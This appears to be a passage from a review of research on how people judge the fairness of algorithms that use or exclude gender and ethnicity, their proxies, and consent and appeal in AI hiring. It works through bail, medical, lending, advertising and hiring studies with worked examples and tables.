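The promise of blindness raised ratings of procedural fairness by 0.22 points, a small effect of about 0.3 standard deviations. It raised interest in applying by 0.11 points, which could be due to chance. The result went against the prediction Morse and Teodorescu had made in earlier theoretical work with two other colleagues that blindness would be the weakest of the three signals of a fair procedure.

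However, it doesn't show that people prefer blindness to equal interview rates. Participants who read about equal rates were hardly more likely than the first group to say that the algorithms ensured equal outcomes or opportunities, so many of them probably didn't understand the explanation. Morse and colleagues also report that the promise about qualified applicants made the algorithms seem less fair than no explanation did, but the averages in the table don't support this. Their regression compared each group with the average of all four, not with the group that read no explanation.

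A bigger limitation is that no participants read about an algorithm that *did* use gender or race. The notice also presented blindness to these attributes as a way of treating applicants equally, and gave participants no reason to think it might harm anyone. The experiment therefore shows that people like blindness when it seems to have no downside.

### How blindness can hurt women

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 defendants with the same criminal record, 800 are men and 200 are women. If a judge released them all before trial, 240 of the men (30%) and 30 of the women (15%) would commit another crime. An algorithm that ignores gender gives everyone the same risk, 270 out of 1,000, or 27%. If the judge detains anyone above 25%, all 200 women go to jail, although their risk is well below the cut-off. With an algorithm that uses gender, the judge would release the women and still detain the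 men.

In general, if women make up a share w of the defendants, and p_w and p_m are the rates at which women and men reoffend, then

blind score = w·p_w + (1 − w)·p_m.

The blind score overstates women's risk by (1 − w)(p_m − p_w), here 0.8 × 15, or 12 percentage points. It understates men's risk by only 3 points because most of the defendants are men. By the same arithmetic, Emma's blind score for on-time graduation was 80, although 86% of girls with her record graduated on time.

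Whether using gender helps women or hurts men depends on the cut-off. If the judge detained only people with a predicted risk above 28%, he or she would release everyone when using the blind algorithm, but would detain all 800 men when using the algorithm that includes gender, without helping any women.

A blind score can overstate Black defendants' risk for another reason. Nyarko, Goel and Sommers, in *Breaking Taboos in Fair Machine Learning*, describe an argument by the legal scholar Sandra Mayson about discriminatory policing. If the police arrest Black men for minor offenses but let White men go, three arrests are a weaker sign of danger for a Black man than for a White man. A blind algorithm counts the arrests equally and so carries the effect of the discrimination into the risk score. (Nyarko and colleagues present this as something that may happen under certain conditions. For gender,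 they cite evidence that blind tools do overestimate women's risk.)

In *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) estimated the risk of diabetes for 18,000 Americans, assuming that screening is worthwhile above a risk of 1.5%. A model that used only age and body mass index gave a slim 30-year-old Asian patient a risk of 1.15%, too low for screening. But close to 2% of Asian patients with that score had diabetes. Leaving out race and ethnicity meant that nearly 14% of Asian patients would miss a screening likely to benefit them, while about 9% of White patients would get one that wasn't worthwhile. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues accept that there may be good reasons to keep race out of medicine, such as discouraging biological determinism, but doing so gives patients of every group worse care.

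### What people choose after reading about the harm

Lawyers in the US have long disagreed about what makes a policy discriminatory. Some hold that it is wrong to sort people by race or gender at all (anticlassification), and others that it is wrong to make a disadvantaged group worse off (antisubordination). The two views conflict when ignoring race or gender harms the group it is supposed to protect, so Nyarko and colleagues used such cases to find out which view the public holds.

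A study in July 2020 recruited 1,009 US adults who matched the population in age, sex and ethnicity. Participants read about tools that estimate how dangerous a defendant would be if released before trial. Half considered race and half considered gender. All participants then chose between a tool that used the attribute and one that did not, and said whether their preference was strong or slight.

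Of those who got no further information, 90% preferred the race-blind tool, and 76% preferred it strongly. Only 65% preferred the gender-blind tool. More than half of those who wanted the tool to use gender explained that women commit fewer crimes, so some people had thought of the argument on their own.

Another 120 participants first read a summary of some experts' views. For race, this was Mayson's argument about arrests. For gender, it was the argument that women are much less likely than men to commit a violent crime after release, so a blind tool overestimates their risk. The conclusion in both summaries was that the *blind* tool discriminates.

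The summary had a large effect. Nyarko and colleagues scored answers from −3 (strongly preferring the blind tool) to 3 (strongly preferring the other tool). After the summary, the average was close to zero for both race and gender. The change was highly significant for race (p < 0.001) but only just significant for gender (p = 0.048), where the initial preference for the blind tool was weaker. Each group had only about 60 people, so the size of the change is uncertain.

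Nyarko and colleagues describe the respondents as largely ambivalent, but the answer scale had no neutral point. An average near zero means that people who wanted a blind tool and people who didn't roughly balanced each other out, and many of them may still have felt strongly.

The researchers ran the same comparison with 209 computer scientists and 249 practicing lawyers. Both groups started with preferences similar to the public's and changed them by a similar amount. Nyarko and colleagues had expected lawyers to change less, since lawyers have been among the most vocal defenders of blindness on principle.

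### Better outcomes or better predictions?

The experts argued both that excluding the protected attribute hurts a disadvantaged group and that it makes the scores wrong. Either claim could have changed people's minds.

Another 613 participants saw only the tools' outcomes, in a hypothetical study. The tool blind to race released half of each group. The tool that used race released between 30% and 70% of Black defendants, and it released more White defendants when it released fewer Black ones. The gender version compared women with men. People supported the second tool more when it released more Black or female defendants, so consequences matter to them.

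But for race, even the version that released 70% of Black defendants got less support than the experts' argument, which contained no release rates. If people cared only about the outcome for Black defendants, one would expect the reverse. Nyarko and colleagues suggest that the experts' examples were easier to relate to. Another possible reason is that the experts explained why the blind tool's predictions were wrong for Black defendants, whereas the release rates showed only that more Black people and fewer White people would go free.

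People's explanations support this second reading. Those who chose the race-specific tool after reading the argument often wrote that it would predict better, and only two clearly said they wanted it to release more Black defendants. They may have been reluctant to admit caring about results, since other research suggests that this can make a person look less moral. But their answers also fit Albach's finding that beliefs about accuracy predict most judgments of fairness.

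Nyarko and colleagues think many people want race excluded because they assume that including it would hurt Black defendants. Their evidence is that participants who got no information answered almost exactly like those who read that the race-specific tool released fewer Black defendants. This explanation is plausible, but 76% of the uninformed group picked the most negative answer, which left little room for that information to lower the ratings further.

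Participants also chose between two reasons for excluding race and gender: that it is wrong to categorize people by them, or that doing so could put more Black people or women in jail. Among those who got no information, only a quarter chose the reason about outcomes. The experts' argument had a larger effect on people who chose that reason, but it also influenced people who had said categorizing is wrong. Evidently, some people who object to categorizing by race will still allow exceptions.

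An earlier study suggests otherwise. According to Nyarko and colleagues, Harrison and colleagues (2020) had people choose between a bail algorithm that used race to make results more equal and a blind one that ignored race and left them unequal. People generally preferred the blind algorithm, even when it was less accurate for one group or granted that group bail less often. They were split only when the algorithm wrongly labeled people a risk more often in one group. So unequal results alone may not be enough to overcome people's preference for a blind algorithm, though unequal rates of this kind of mistake sometimes are.

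### Fair outright, fair if accurate, fair if unequal

In *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues studied nine predictors of reoffending and 30 predictors of whether someone stopped by the New York police was carrying an illegal weapon. For each predictor, 200 US crowdworkers said whether it was fair to use it, whether it was fair if it made the predictions more accurate, and whether it was still fair if it gave one group more falsely high risk scores. Albach describes how support for every predictor of reoffending fell under this last condition.

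Race and sex were in the lowest-rated set under all three questions. Support for predictors was higher if they improved accuracy. The paper shows the results for each predictor in a chart, but the same researchers had already asked 100 crowdworkers about bail for *The Case for Process Fairness in Learning* (2016), and Nyarko and colleagues quote the figures:

| Predictor | Fair to use | Fair to use if it improves accuracy |
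|---|---|---|
| Race | 21% | 42% |
| Gender | 26% | 55% |

A gain in accuracy roughly doubled support for using race and gender, but 58% still rejected race and 45% still rejected gender. If nobody switched from support to objection, about 73% of those who first objected to race and 61% of those who first objected to gender kept objecting.

These questions probably make people look more flexible than they are. Someone who has just called using race unfair and is then asked "what if it's more accurate?" may take the question as a hint to reconsider. Nyarko and colleagues avoided this problem by giving different information to different people. For the later survey, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues also excluded respondents who became less favorable when a predictor improved accuracy, or more favorable when it widened a disparity, because they considered such answers careless. The remaining respondents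 therefore either changed their answers in the expected direction or didn't change them. But the exclusions affected under 5% of respondents, so they can't explain much of the result.

However, the question doesn't specify how large the gain in accuracy is. A person might reject the use of race for an improvement of 0.2 percentage points but accept it for an improvement of 10. Yu and colleagues gained about 0.2 points for online students by adding four protected attributes.

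Grgić-Hlača and colleagues also checked whether leaving out unpopular predictors would make results less equal. They trained an algorithm on each of the 512 combinations of the nine predictors of reoffending. For each algorithm, they added the gap in false alarms between White and non-White defendants to the gap in missed reoffenders. Algorithms that used only widely accepted predictors had small gaps but were less accurate. So in these data, someone who rejects race in order to get equal error rates would usually get them. Part of this result is trivial, because an algorithm with no predictors gives everyone the same score and so has no gap. Equal error rates also don't guarantee that a score is right about each group's risk, which was the problem for the women in the bail example.

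### Correcting a mistake or giving priority

People react differently to an algorithm that favors a disadvantaged group on purpose. In *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025) told 1,193 Americans about an algorithm that recommended either whom to interview for a job or whom to release on bail. Some participants read that it treated all groups equally. Others read that, among people with similar qualifications or criminal records, it prioritized groups that had suffered discrimination in the past (an "affirmative" algorithm), and others that it prioritized groups that had been favored. The rest read nothing about how it treated groups.

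Everyone rated the algorithm's fairness from 0 to 6. The table shows how far each version fell below the one that treated all groups equally:

| What participants read | Hiring | Bail |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about groups | −0.67 | −1.14 |
| It prioritizes historically marginalized groups | −1.22 | −1.99 |
| It prioritizes historically favored groups | −2.11 | −2.24 |

People thought it clearly fairer to prioritize marginalized groups than favored ones in hiring, but in bail decisions the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. More liberal participants trusted and supported the affirmative algorithm more in hiring, and in bail decisions, non-White participants considered it fairer than White participants did.

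The ratings don't show that people insist on excluding race, because an algorithm can use race and still treat groups equally in Lima and colleagues' sense. But the bail result is hard to reconcile with the experiment by Nyarko and colleagues. Lima's affirmative algorithm was more likely to recommend release for a member of a marginalized group than for someone else with a similar record. If Mayson is right about arrests, the race-specific tool would do the same for Black defendants. Yet people rated the affirmative algorithm about as unfair as a discriminatory one, while those in Nyarko's experiment were about evenly divided on the race-specific tool after reading Mayson's argument.

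The wording probably accounts for much of this difference. Lima's participants read that the algorithm "prioritized" a group, which sounds like a favor. Nyarko's participants read that the blind tool overestimated the risk posed by Black defendants, which makes using race sound like correcting a mistake. But the studies also used different questions and samples, and Lima and colleagues didn't name any groups, so the exact effect of the wording is unknown. An experiment could measure it by describing the same algorithm both ways.

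Reminders of discrimination don't seem to have the same effect as pointing out a mistake. Before they saw the algorithm, some of Lima's participants read two paragraphs about how companies or courts had long discriminated against marginalized groups and still did. This made no significant difference to their ratings of any algorithm. In the hiring study, the researchers recruited these participants a week after the others, which weakens the comparison, but in the bail study they recruited everyone at the same time. Unlike Mayson's argument, the two paragraphs didn't explain why two people with the same record might pose different risks.

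### When an unequal result seems justified

If the objection to using gender and ethnicity depends on consequences, it matters which consequences people consider unfair. One complication is that an algorithm can be more accurate for one group just because the groups have different base rates. Suppose 5% of one group and 15% of another have cancer. A useless test that always returns "no cancer" is right for 95% of the first group and 85% of the second.

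Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, asked 85 people, most of them with some technical background, about an AI system for detecting cancer in two races, A and B. The researchers thought base rates would confuse participants, so they described differences in accuracy instead. In one question, a model trained only on Race A was 88% accurate, and a model trained only on Race B was 78% accurate. Participants rated the fairness of three possible final systems. One was 88% accurate for both races, another was 83% accurate for both, and the third was 88% accurate for Race A and 78% for Race B.

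Participants preferred a final system that was equally accurate for both races when the separate models were equally accurate, or when they knew nothing about those models. But when the separate models' accuracy differed by ten points, the system that kept the gap got the highest average rating. Its lead was clear over the system that set accuracy for both races midway between the two models, but less certain over the one that matched the better model's accuracy for both races.

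The result of that last comparison is odd, since raising Race B to 88% would help Race B without hurting Race A. Tong and colleagues suggest that participants treated the results of the separate models as a natural starting point. Participants may also have doubted that a system could reach 88% for Race B.

The cause of the gap also mattered. When accuracy was higher for Race A and Race A had three or 20 times as much training data, participants had no significant preference among the three systems. They more clearly favored keeping the gap when accuracy was higher for the race with less data, because a shortage of data couldn't explain the other race's lower accuracy.

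This is limited evidence about the public. Fewer than a quarter of the 380 people who started the survey finished it and passed the checks, and nobody was asked whether the system should use race as a predictor. But it suggests that people who judge an algorithm by its results don't necessarily want the same results for every group, and that they also want to know what causes a difference.

### A strong default with exceptions

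Many people strongly object to using gender and ethnicity by default, but will accept it for a good enough reason. One reason that seems to persuade people well is that a score calculated without them is wrong about a disadvantaged group. An unspecified gain in accuracy persuades some people, and simply being told that the algorithm will favor a group persuades few. Tetlock and colleagues' taboo account, in which people treat some statistics as off limits however accurate they are, may describe those who object whatever the reason.

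It is hard to say how many people want the attribute left out in every case. About half of Nyarko's participants still preferred a blind tool after reading the experts' argument, but some may have doubted the argument. Others may have accepted it but worried that courts would misuse race once they were allowed to use it, a risk Nyarko and colleagues also warn about. To find out, researchers would have to ask respondents whether they believe that blindness hurts the group in question, and then count those who believe it does and still want the attribute left out.

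The default is weaker for gender than for race, and US constitutional law draws a similar distinction. Courts apply strict scrutiny when a government uses race, so the government must have a compelling reason and use race no more than that reason requires. They apply a less demanding test for gender. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected Eric Loomis's claim that his sentencing violated his right to due process because the risk tool COMPAS took his gender into account. The court reasoned that the tool used gender to make its predictions more accurate. It did not decide whether using gender violated his right to equal protection.

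Nyarko and colleagues propose that policymakers build a blind and a group-specific version of an algorithm, compare them on past data, and use the group-specific one only if it benefits the protected group. They add that this might be illegal. In 2009 the US Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had thrown out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because no Black candidate had scored high enough to be promoted.

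It is uncertain how far these findings apply to schools and employers, because the experiments that explained the harm of blindness all concerned bail. Releasing one defendant doesn't require jailing another, but in hiring, one applicant's gain is usually another's loss, which might make people less willing to adjust scores by group. An employer could still make an argument like Mayson's. If women with a two-year gap in their employment have usually spent it caring for children, and later do better work than men with the same gap, an algorithm that is blind to gender would underrate these women. Researchers could present that argument to job applicants and test whether it changes as many minds as the one about arrests did.

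## What do people think of data that stand in for gender or ethnicity?

An employer can take gender out of its hiring algorithm and still penalize women. If most of the applicants with a two-year gap in employment are mothers, the gap is a *proxy* for gender, a predictor that isn't a protected attribute but correlates with one closely enough to carry information about it. People often miss such connections, and they object more when someone points them out. It is less clear whether they then object to the proxy as strongly as to gender itself.

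### How an algorithm recovers gender from a university

Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply to an engineering firm. Of these, 80 women and 10 men went to Hillcrest, a university that used to admit only women. The other 20 women and 90 men went to another university, Weston.

The firm's algorithm learned from past employees with the same mix of genders and universities. Their managers favored men and gave good reviews to 70% of the men and 50% of the women, whichever university they had attended. The firm interviews anyone whose predicted chance of a good review is above 60%.

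An algorithm that uses gender gives every man 70% and every woman 50%, so only men get interviews. If the firm removes gender and trains the algorithm again, it can only average over everyone from the same university:

Hillcrest: (80 × 50% + 10 × 70%) / 90 ≈ 52%

Weston: (20 × 50% + 90 × 70%) / 110 ≈ 66%

| | Women interviewed | Men interviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm uses gender | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
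| Gender removed | 20 of 100 | 90 of 100 |

This is the same calculation as for the blind score in the bail example, done separately for each university. The more women a university has, the closer its score is to the women's score. If Hillcrest had no men, removing gender would not change its graduates' scores.

The university became a useful predictor only when the firm removed gender. Before that, it didn't improve the algorithm's predictions, because women from Hillcrest got reviews as good as those of women from Weston. The result also looks less like discrimination than before, since 20 women now get interviews and the 10 men from Hillcrest don't.

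Many proxies are much harder to spot than a former women's college. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives the example of a person's browsing history, which can reveal gender even if no single website does. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) points out that an algorithm can build a proxy from several predictors that each look harmless.

The arithmetic shows how quickly weak clues add up. If a fact is 1.5 times as common among women as among men, someone who knows only that fact about a person can be 60% sure that she is a woman. Ten such facts, if they are independent and all point the same way, multiply the odds by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, which makes it 98%. (Real clues overlap and often point in different directions, but a large company may have thousands of them.)

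### Facebook's advertising audiences

Facebook's Lookalike Audiences tool let advertisers upload a list of people, such as current customers, and found other users who resembled them. After a lawsuit over housing discrimination, Facebook agreed in 2019 to offer a modified version, called Special Ad Audiences, for housing, credit and job ads. The new tool ignored age, gender, relationship status, religious and political views, and other information, including some obvious proxies for protected attributes, such as school and zip code.

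Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, tested both tools with lists of 10,000 New York voters. When the list contained only women, 96.1% of the people who saw the ad through the old tool were women, compared with 91.2% through the new tool. When the list contained only men, over 99% of the people who saw the ad through the old tool were men, compared with over 95% through the new tool.

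The researchers also acted as an employer looking for people similar to its current staff, using a list of Facebook's own employees. The new tool showed their job ad to an audience that was 88% male, compared with 54% male when they used a list of random Americans.

The evidence on race is weaker, because Facebook doesn't report the race of the people who see an ad. Sapiezynski and colleagues estimated how much the new tool's audiences overlapped with large lists of North Carolina voters. An audience based on Black voters included about 62% of the reachable people on the Black list and 12% of those on the white list. But most people in the audience were on neither list, so the researchers call this result only suggestive.

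They didn't accuse Facebook of building the tool badly. Facebook said the tool looked for similarities in online behavior, and men and women evidently behave differently enough online for it to recover much of the gender difference. A 2022 settlement shifted the remedy from removing predictors to checking outcomes. Meta, Facebook's parent company, stopped using the tool for housing ads and developed a system to reduce disparities in who sees them, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*

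### Do people notice a proxy?

Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested whether people notice bias that comes from a proxy. They asked 350 people in the US to judge, with an AI's help, whether loan applicants would repay on time. Each participant judged two rounds of ten applicants. In each round, the AI predicted that three of the five men but only two of the five women would repay on time.

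The AI used the applicant's gender for some participants and the applicant's university for the others, who saw profiles without gender. The universities included women's colleges such as Bryn Mawr, and the researchers had altered the data so that attending a women's college counted against an applicant. Some participants also saw a chart that explained each prediction by showing how far each fact had pushed it toward "on time" or "late".

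Between the rounds, the researchers told everyone that the AI had favored men. They also showed some of the university group how strongly each college was associated with women or men. The rest of that group read only a general warning about proxies, which used the example of zip code standing in for race.

After each round, participants rated on a five-point scale whether they agreed that the AI was fair across genders. The table shows how much each kind of information changed their ratings, with an asterisk for statistically significant changes:

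| Information added | AI used gender | AI used university |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations | −0.89* | +0.11 |
| The AI favored men (no explanations) | −0.29 | −0.21 |
| The AI favored men, and which colleges are linked to women (no explanations) | Not tested | −0.42* |
| The AI favored men (with explanations) | −0.01 | −0.43* |
| The AI favored men, and which colleges are linked to women (with explanations) | Not tested | −0.66* |

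Explanations made the bias much more noticeable when the AI used gender, but not when it used the university. Seeing that Bryn Mawr lowers a score reveals bias only to someone who knows that Bryn Mawr is a women's college. One participant concluded, "The applicant didn't go to a good college." Another suspected that it was a women's college but couldn't tell from the charts whether the AI was discriminating.

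Telling people about the correlation lowered their ratings. Without explanations, ratings fell significantly only when participants learned which colleges were linked to women. With explanations, ratings fell significantly even when participants learned only that the AI favored men, and fell further when they also learned about the colleges.

But the comparison is a bit unfair to the university group, who had to judge whether the AI treated men and women equally without seeing the applicants' genders. Even someone who knew about women's colleges might have hesitated to call the AI biased after ten applicants. The question was also about gender bias, so the ratings don't show whether participants thought it fair to use someone's university.

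Noticing the bias also didn't reliably lead people to correct it. When the AI used gender, explanations made it seem less fair but still lowered participants' approval rate for women by 13 percentage points. In the university group, approval of women fell by 7 points. Learning about the AI's bias and the link to women's colleges then raised it by 10 points among participants who had explanations. But one participant still trusted the AI after learning about its bias, writing that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to."

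### What people do when someone points out the link

The Behavioural Insights Team's *Fairness perceptions of algorithms and proxy information* measured objections with money instead of ratings. In this 2019 experiment, some participants played bankers and chose between two ways of deciding on loans. Bank A used financial information such as salary, employment and debt, while Bank B used advanced computing and a broader range of personal information. Bankers earned £5 for choosing Bank A and £6.50 for choosing Bank B.

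Another 1,828 people in the UK then each saw one banker who had chosen Bank A and one who had chosen Bank B, and could move money between them. They knew that the researchers would carry out one in five of these decisions. Moving 75p from Bank B's banker to Bank A's made the two bankers' pay equal, so anyone who moved more left Bank B's banker with less than Bank A's.

A quarter of the participants read only the neutral description of Bank B. Others also read that the bank used information that may link to gender, such as salary and occupation, and so "may end up offering different levels of credit to men and women." The ethnicity version was similar but added postcode to the list of information. In the last version, the bank used social media data and might treat people with a large social media presence differently from those with a small one.

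| Description of Bank B | Average amount moved to Bank A's banker | Moved more than 75p |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28p | 17.5% |
| Data linked to gender | 62p | 31.8% |
| Data linked to ethnicity | 63p | 33.5% |
| Social media data | 76p | 33.8% |

All three warnings made people take significantly more from Bank B's banker, and their effects didn't differ significantly. That is surprising if people were mainly defending protected attributes, because having few followers isn't one. People may have disliked any unequal treatment that they couldn't see a good reason for, or disliked the use of social media for other reasons, such as privacy.

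Each warning mentioned both the data and the unequal treatment that might follow, so participants could have been objecting to either. No participant read about a bank that used gender or ethnicity directly, so the experiment can't show whether they would have punished such a bank more.

One detail does suggest that people overlook proxies. Bank A used salary too, so its loans could also have differed between men and women. People were warned about this only for Bank B, and on average they moved money to Bank A's banker. They may have thought that Bank B's wider range of data made the problem worse, but it seems at least as likely that few of them considered Bank A's use of salary.

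The warnings had a moderate effect, increasing the average transfer by 35p to 45p after adjusting for participants' demographics. When participants who had read the neutral description were asked to imagine that Bank B avoided UK corporation tax, they moved 127p more than before. The Behavioural Insights Team concludes that people minded the proxies about a third as much as tax avoidance. This comparison is rough because no real money depended on the tax question.

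Participants then had to assume that Bank B's predictions were more accurate than Bank A's. Among those who hadn't already believed this, people who had read the neutral description became about 39p more generous to Bank B's banker, while people who had read about gender or ethnicity hardly changed their decision. People who already expected Bank B to be more accurate became more generous even after reading about gender or ethnicity. The question was again hypothetical, but the answers suggest that a claim of accuracy does little to reassure people who doubt the algorithm and have just read that it may discriminate.

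### Names and language in hiring tools

Employers now use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to read applications, and a résumé contains many possible proxies for gender or ethnicity. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés. The versions of a résumé had the same work history, education and skills but differed in name, title, pronouns, affiliations and a few descriptive phrases. For example, a résumé might describe a woman as an "understanding" professional and "people manager", and a man as a "technical" professional and "technical lead".

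Five models, including GPT-4o-mini, estimated a suitable salary for each version. Every model gave higher estimates for men on average, by 1% to 2.8%. In a smaller test with four of the models, Keita and colleagues separated the name, title and pronouns from the descriptive phrases. They had each model act as both an ordinary recruiter and a senior HR expert, for eight cases in total. A man's name, title and pronouns raised the estimate in four cases, while phrases typical of men raised it in all eight.

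So an employer that hid applicants' names might leave much of the gap in place. The phrases aren't pure proxies, though, because they also describe the job. A "technical lead" may earn more than a "people manager", which could explain some of the difference. The models were also fairly old by late 2026, and newer ones may behave differently.

There still seems to be no research on whether applicants, recruiters or other ordinary people can spot proxies in hiring tools. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment by Wilson and colleagues in which 528 people screened résumés with a simulated AI that preferred applicants of certain races. They followed its recommendations up to 90% of the time, even when it was only moderately biased. They may have missed the bias, or noticed it and trusted the AI anyway, as some of Goyal's participants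 did.

### Do proxies seem fairer, or do people miss the connection?

People sometimes rate a proxy as fairer than the attribute it stands in for. Kiviat's respondents rated zip code as much fairer to use than race in car insurance, although many US neighborhoods are segregated by race.

Such gaps probably arise partly because people miss the connection between the data and gender or ethnicity. Goyal's participants judged the AI less fair after learning about the colleges, and people similarly became less supportive of predictors of reoffending after reading how those predictors affect Black defendants. Sapiezynski and colleagues also cite work suggesting that people are good at judging whether a predictor is relevant or private but bad at foreseeing its effect on outcomes.

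But there is some evidence that people can see a connection without minding it much. In the bail survey by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, respondents who believed that group membership can cause a predictor were not clearly more or less likely to call it unfair. When the AI in Goyal's experiment used gender, participants who had explanations and had learned about its bias rated it 1.01 points lower than uninformed participants did. When it used the university, the difference was only 0.46 points, even for those who also knew about the colleges. However, some of them had trouble remembering which colleges were which, and the uninformed participants in the two groups may have given different ratings to begin with.

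An informed person can also have a good reason to treat proxies differently, for example by accepting the use of salary but rejecting the use of Hillcrest. Salary is linked to gender, but it helps predict who will repay a loan even among women. Graduating from Hillcrest doesn't help the engineering firm predict how well a woman will work, and it lowers her score only because most Hillcrest graduates are women.

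Researchers could separate the two explanations by describing three algorithms that disadvantage women equally, one using gender, one using attendance at a women's college and one using salary, and telling only half the participants how college and salary are linked to gender. If participants who know about the link rate the use of college as harshly as the use of gender, people had been tolerating it because they didn't see the connection. If they still rate it as fairer, they think a proxy is more acceptable than the attribute itself.

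## Do consent, notice and appeal make these decisions acceptable?

An employer can also keep its predictors but tell applicants which data it uses, ask their permission or let them appeal. These measures give people some *control over data*, a say over whether an organization collects, infers or uses information about them. This is different from control over an attribute. An applicant can agree to the use of her ethnicity, which she can't change. A shopper may have no say over whether the store sells his purchase records to an insurer, even though he can change what he buys.

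### When refusing is costly

Consent means little if people would lose something they need by refusing. Suppose a job application has a box that says the company may use your ethnicity, and nobody can apply without ticking it. An applicant who needs work will probably tick it, and so will a student if a university requires it for a place on a course. This shows only that they would rather agree than lose the chance of a job or a place.

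People sometimes take part in procedures they consider illegitimate. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, asked 1,919 US job seekers whether employers that use AI in hiring have the right to decide this way, and whether they would apply to such employers. On five-point scales, legitimacy averaged 2.85 and intention to apply 3.24. Respondents who rated legitimacy higher were generally more willing to apply, but about 8% doubted the legitimacy of AI hiring and intended to apply anyway. Employers therefore can't assume that everyone who applies approves of AI hiring.

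Notice has a similar weakness if people can't act on it. Wang and colleagues explain that New York City requires employers that use certain hiring algorithms to tell candidates how to request an alternative process, but doesn't require them to provide one.

Even when refusing carries no direct penalty, other people's consent can undo its benefit. At the engineering firm in the earlier example, 70% of men and 50% of women got good reviews. If half the applicants are women and the firm has no other information about them, everyone scores 60% when gender isn't used. Suppose the firm asks applicants whether it may use their gender. The men agree, because their score rises to 70%, and the women refuse. If the firm then uses refusal as a predictor, it acts as a proxy for being a woman, and everyone who refused scores 50%.

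### The norms of the setting

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed a theory of privacy called *contextual integrity*, in which consent is only one consideration. On this theory, every social setting has norms about who may pass on what information, about whom, to whom and under what conditions, such as with permission or in confidence. People violate privacy when they break the norms of the setting in which someone shared the information.

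For example, a student might tell her university's disability office that she is dyslexic to get extra time in exams. The office can tell the examiners. If it also tells a company where she has applied for a job, it breaks the norms under which she shared the information, even if the small print of a form she signed at enrollment allowed it. By contrast, a teacher can look up a student's absences without asking permission, and few people would object.

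Jack's teachers already know his gender, so his parents can hardly complain that the information has reached the wrong people. This fits the survey by Gajavalli and colleagues, in which students thought demographic data harmful to use but not especially private. The parents could still say that a school's norms don't allow it to predict his graduation from his gender. But dropout prediction is fairly new, so people may not agree on what those norms are. Established norms can also be unjust, as when many employers considered it normal to reserve jobs for men.

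### Students who don't want to be watched

In *AI Sensing and Intervention in Higher Education*, Han, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked 132 university students in Australia about software that tracks students' gaze or facial expressions to work out whether they need help. The students watched six videos. In some, the software displayed a hint, and in others it called a teacher. Two of the videos didn't mention any tracking.

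When students knew the software was tracking them, they agreed less that it would make learning easier (2.56 out of 5, compared with 3.60) and expected to feel more anxious (4.22, compared with 3.03). Everyone first saw the two videos without tracking, so the order may explain some of the difference.

The students then compared six concerns two at a time and chose the one that worried them more. The table shows roughly how often they chose each concern and its strength in a Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning such choices into a ranking.

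| Concern about the technology | How often students chose it | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy: having no choice about whether and how it is used | 78% | 0.39 |
| Privacy: not controlling the private information it holds | 70% | 0.27 |
| Transparency: not knowing how it evaluates attention and emotions | 41% | 0.09 |
| Learning: it doesn't help students learn effectively | 40% | 0.09 |
| Accuracy: it misjudges when students need help | 38% | 0.08 |
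| Fairness: it doesn't treat students equally and fairly | 36% | 0.08 |

In this model, the probability that a student chooses concern i over concern j is

P(i over j) = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ),

where s is a concern's strength. For autonomy against fairness, that is 0.39 / 0.47, or 83%. For transparency against fairness, it is only 53%, so the order of the bottom four means little.

In a separate set of ratings, students were most worried about the university not asking for their consent or letting them opt out. So they cared a lot about control over their data, at least for software that watches their faces.

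The low position of fairness is weaker evidence that students cared little about discrimination. When they rated fairness separately, it again came last, with an average of 2.73 out of 5, but that score combined a statement about discrimination by, for example, race and gender with two others, about getting less support than other students and about only privileged students having access to the system. Students who don't want a system have little reason to worry about missing out on it. Han and colleagues also suggest that students may have been more interested in avoiding the tracking altogether. Opting out would also protect students from any bias in the system, but job applicants can't protect themselves this way, because they won't get the job if they refuse to be assessed.

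Students preferred getting a hint to having a teacher come over, partly because they feared embarrassment in front of their classmates. They worried more about the system sharing their emotional states with teachers and others than about a data breach. This fits the theory of contextual integrity, under which the same information can be acceptable on a student's own screen but not on a teacher's.

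### Which procedures job seekers want

In hiring, people did want a human involved. Wang and colleagues ran a *conjoint experiment*, in which each job seeker saw eight pairs of hiring systems and chose which one in each pair they would rather be evaluated by. A computer set each system's features at random, so systems with and without an appeal were otherwise alike on average, and any difference in how often people chose them was due to the appeal.

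| Change to the system | Effect on the chance that people choose it (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The AI makes suggestions and a human decides, instead of the AI deciding alone | +28.7 |
| The AI screens applicants and a human decides among those who pass, instead of the AI deciding alone | +25.7 |
| It wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants, instead of 30% | +28.5 |
| Rejected applicants can get a human to review the decision (appeal) | +15.6 |
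| Applicants can choose a human evaluation from the start (opt-out) | +12.9 |
| It gives a meaningful explanation | +12.8 |
| It has an independent bias audit | +6.8 |

Job seekers also rated how acceptable each system was. Every feature affected these ratings in the same direction as it affected their choices, and the features ranked in a similar order. The opt-out is the closest thing in the experiment to meaningful consent, because an applicant who refuses the AI is still considered.

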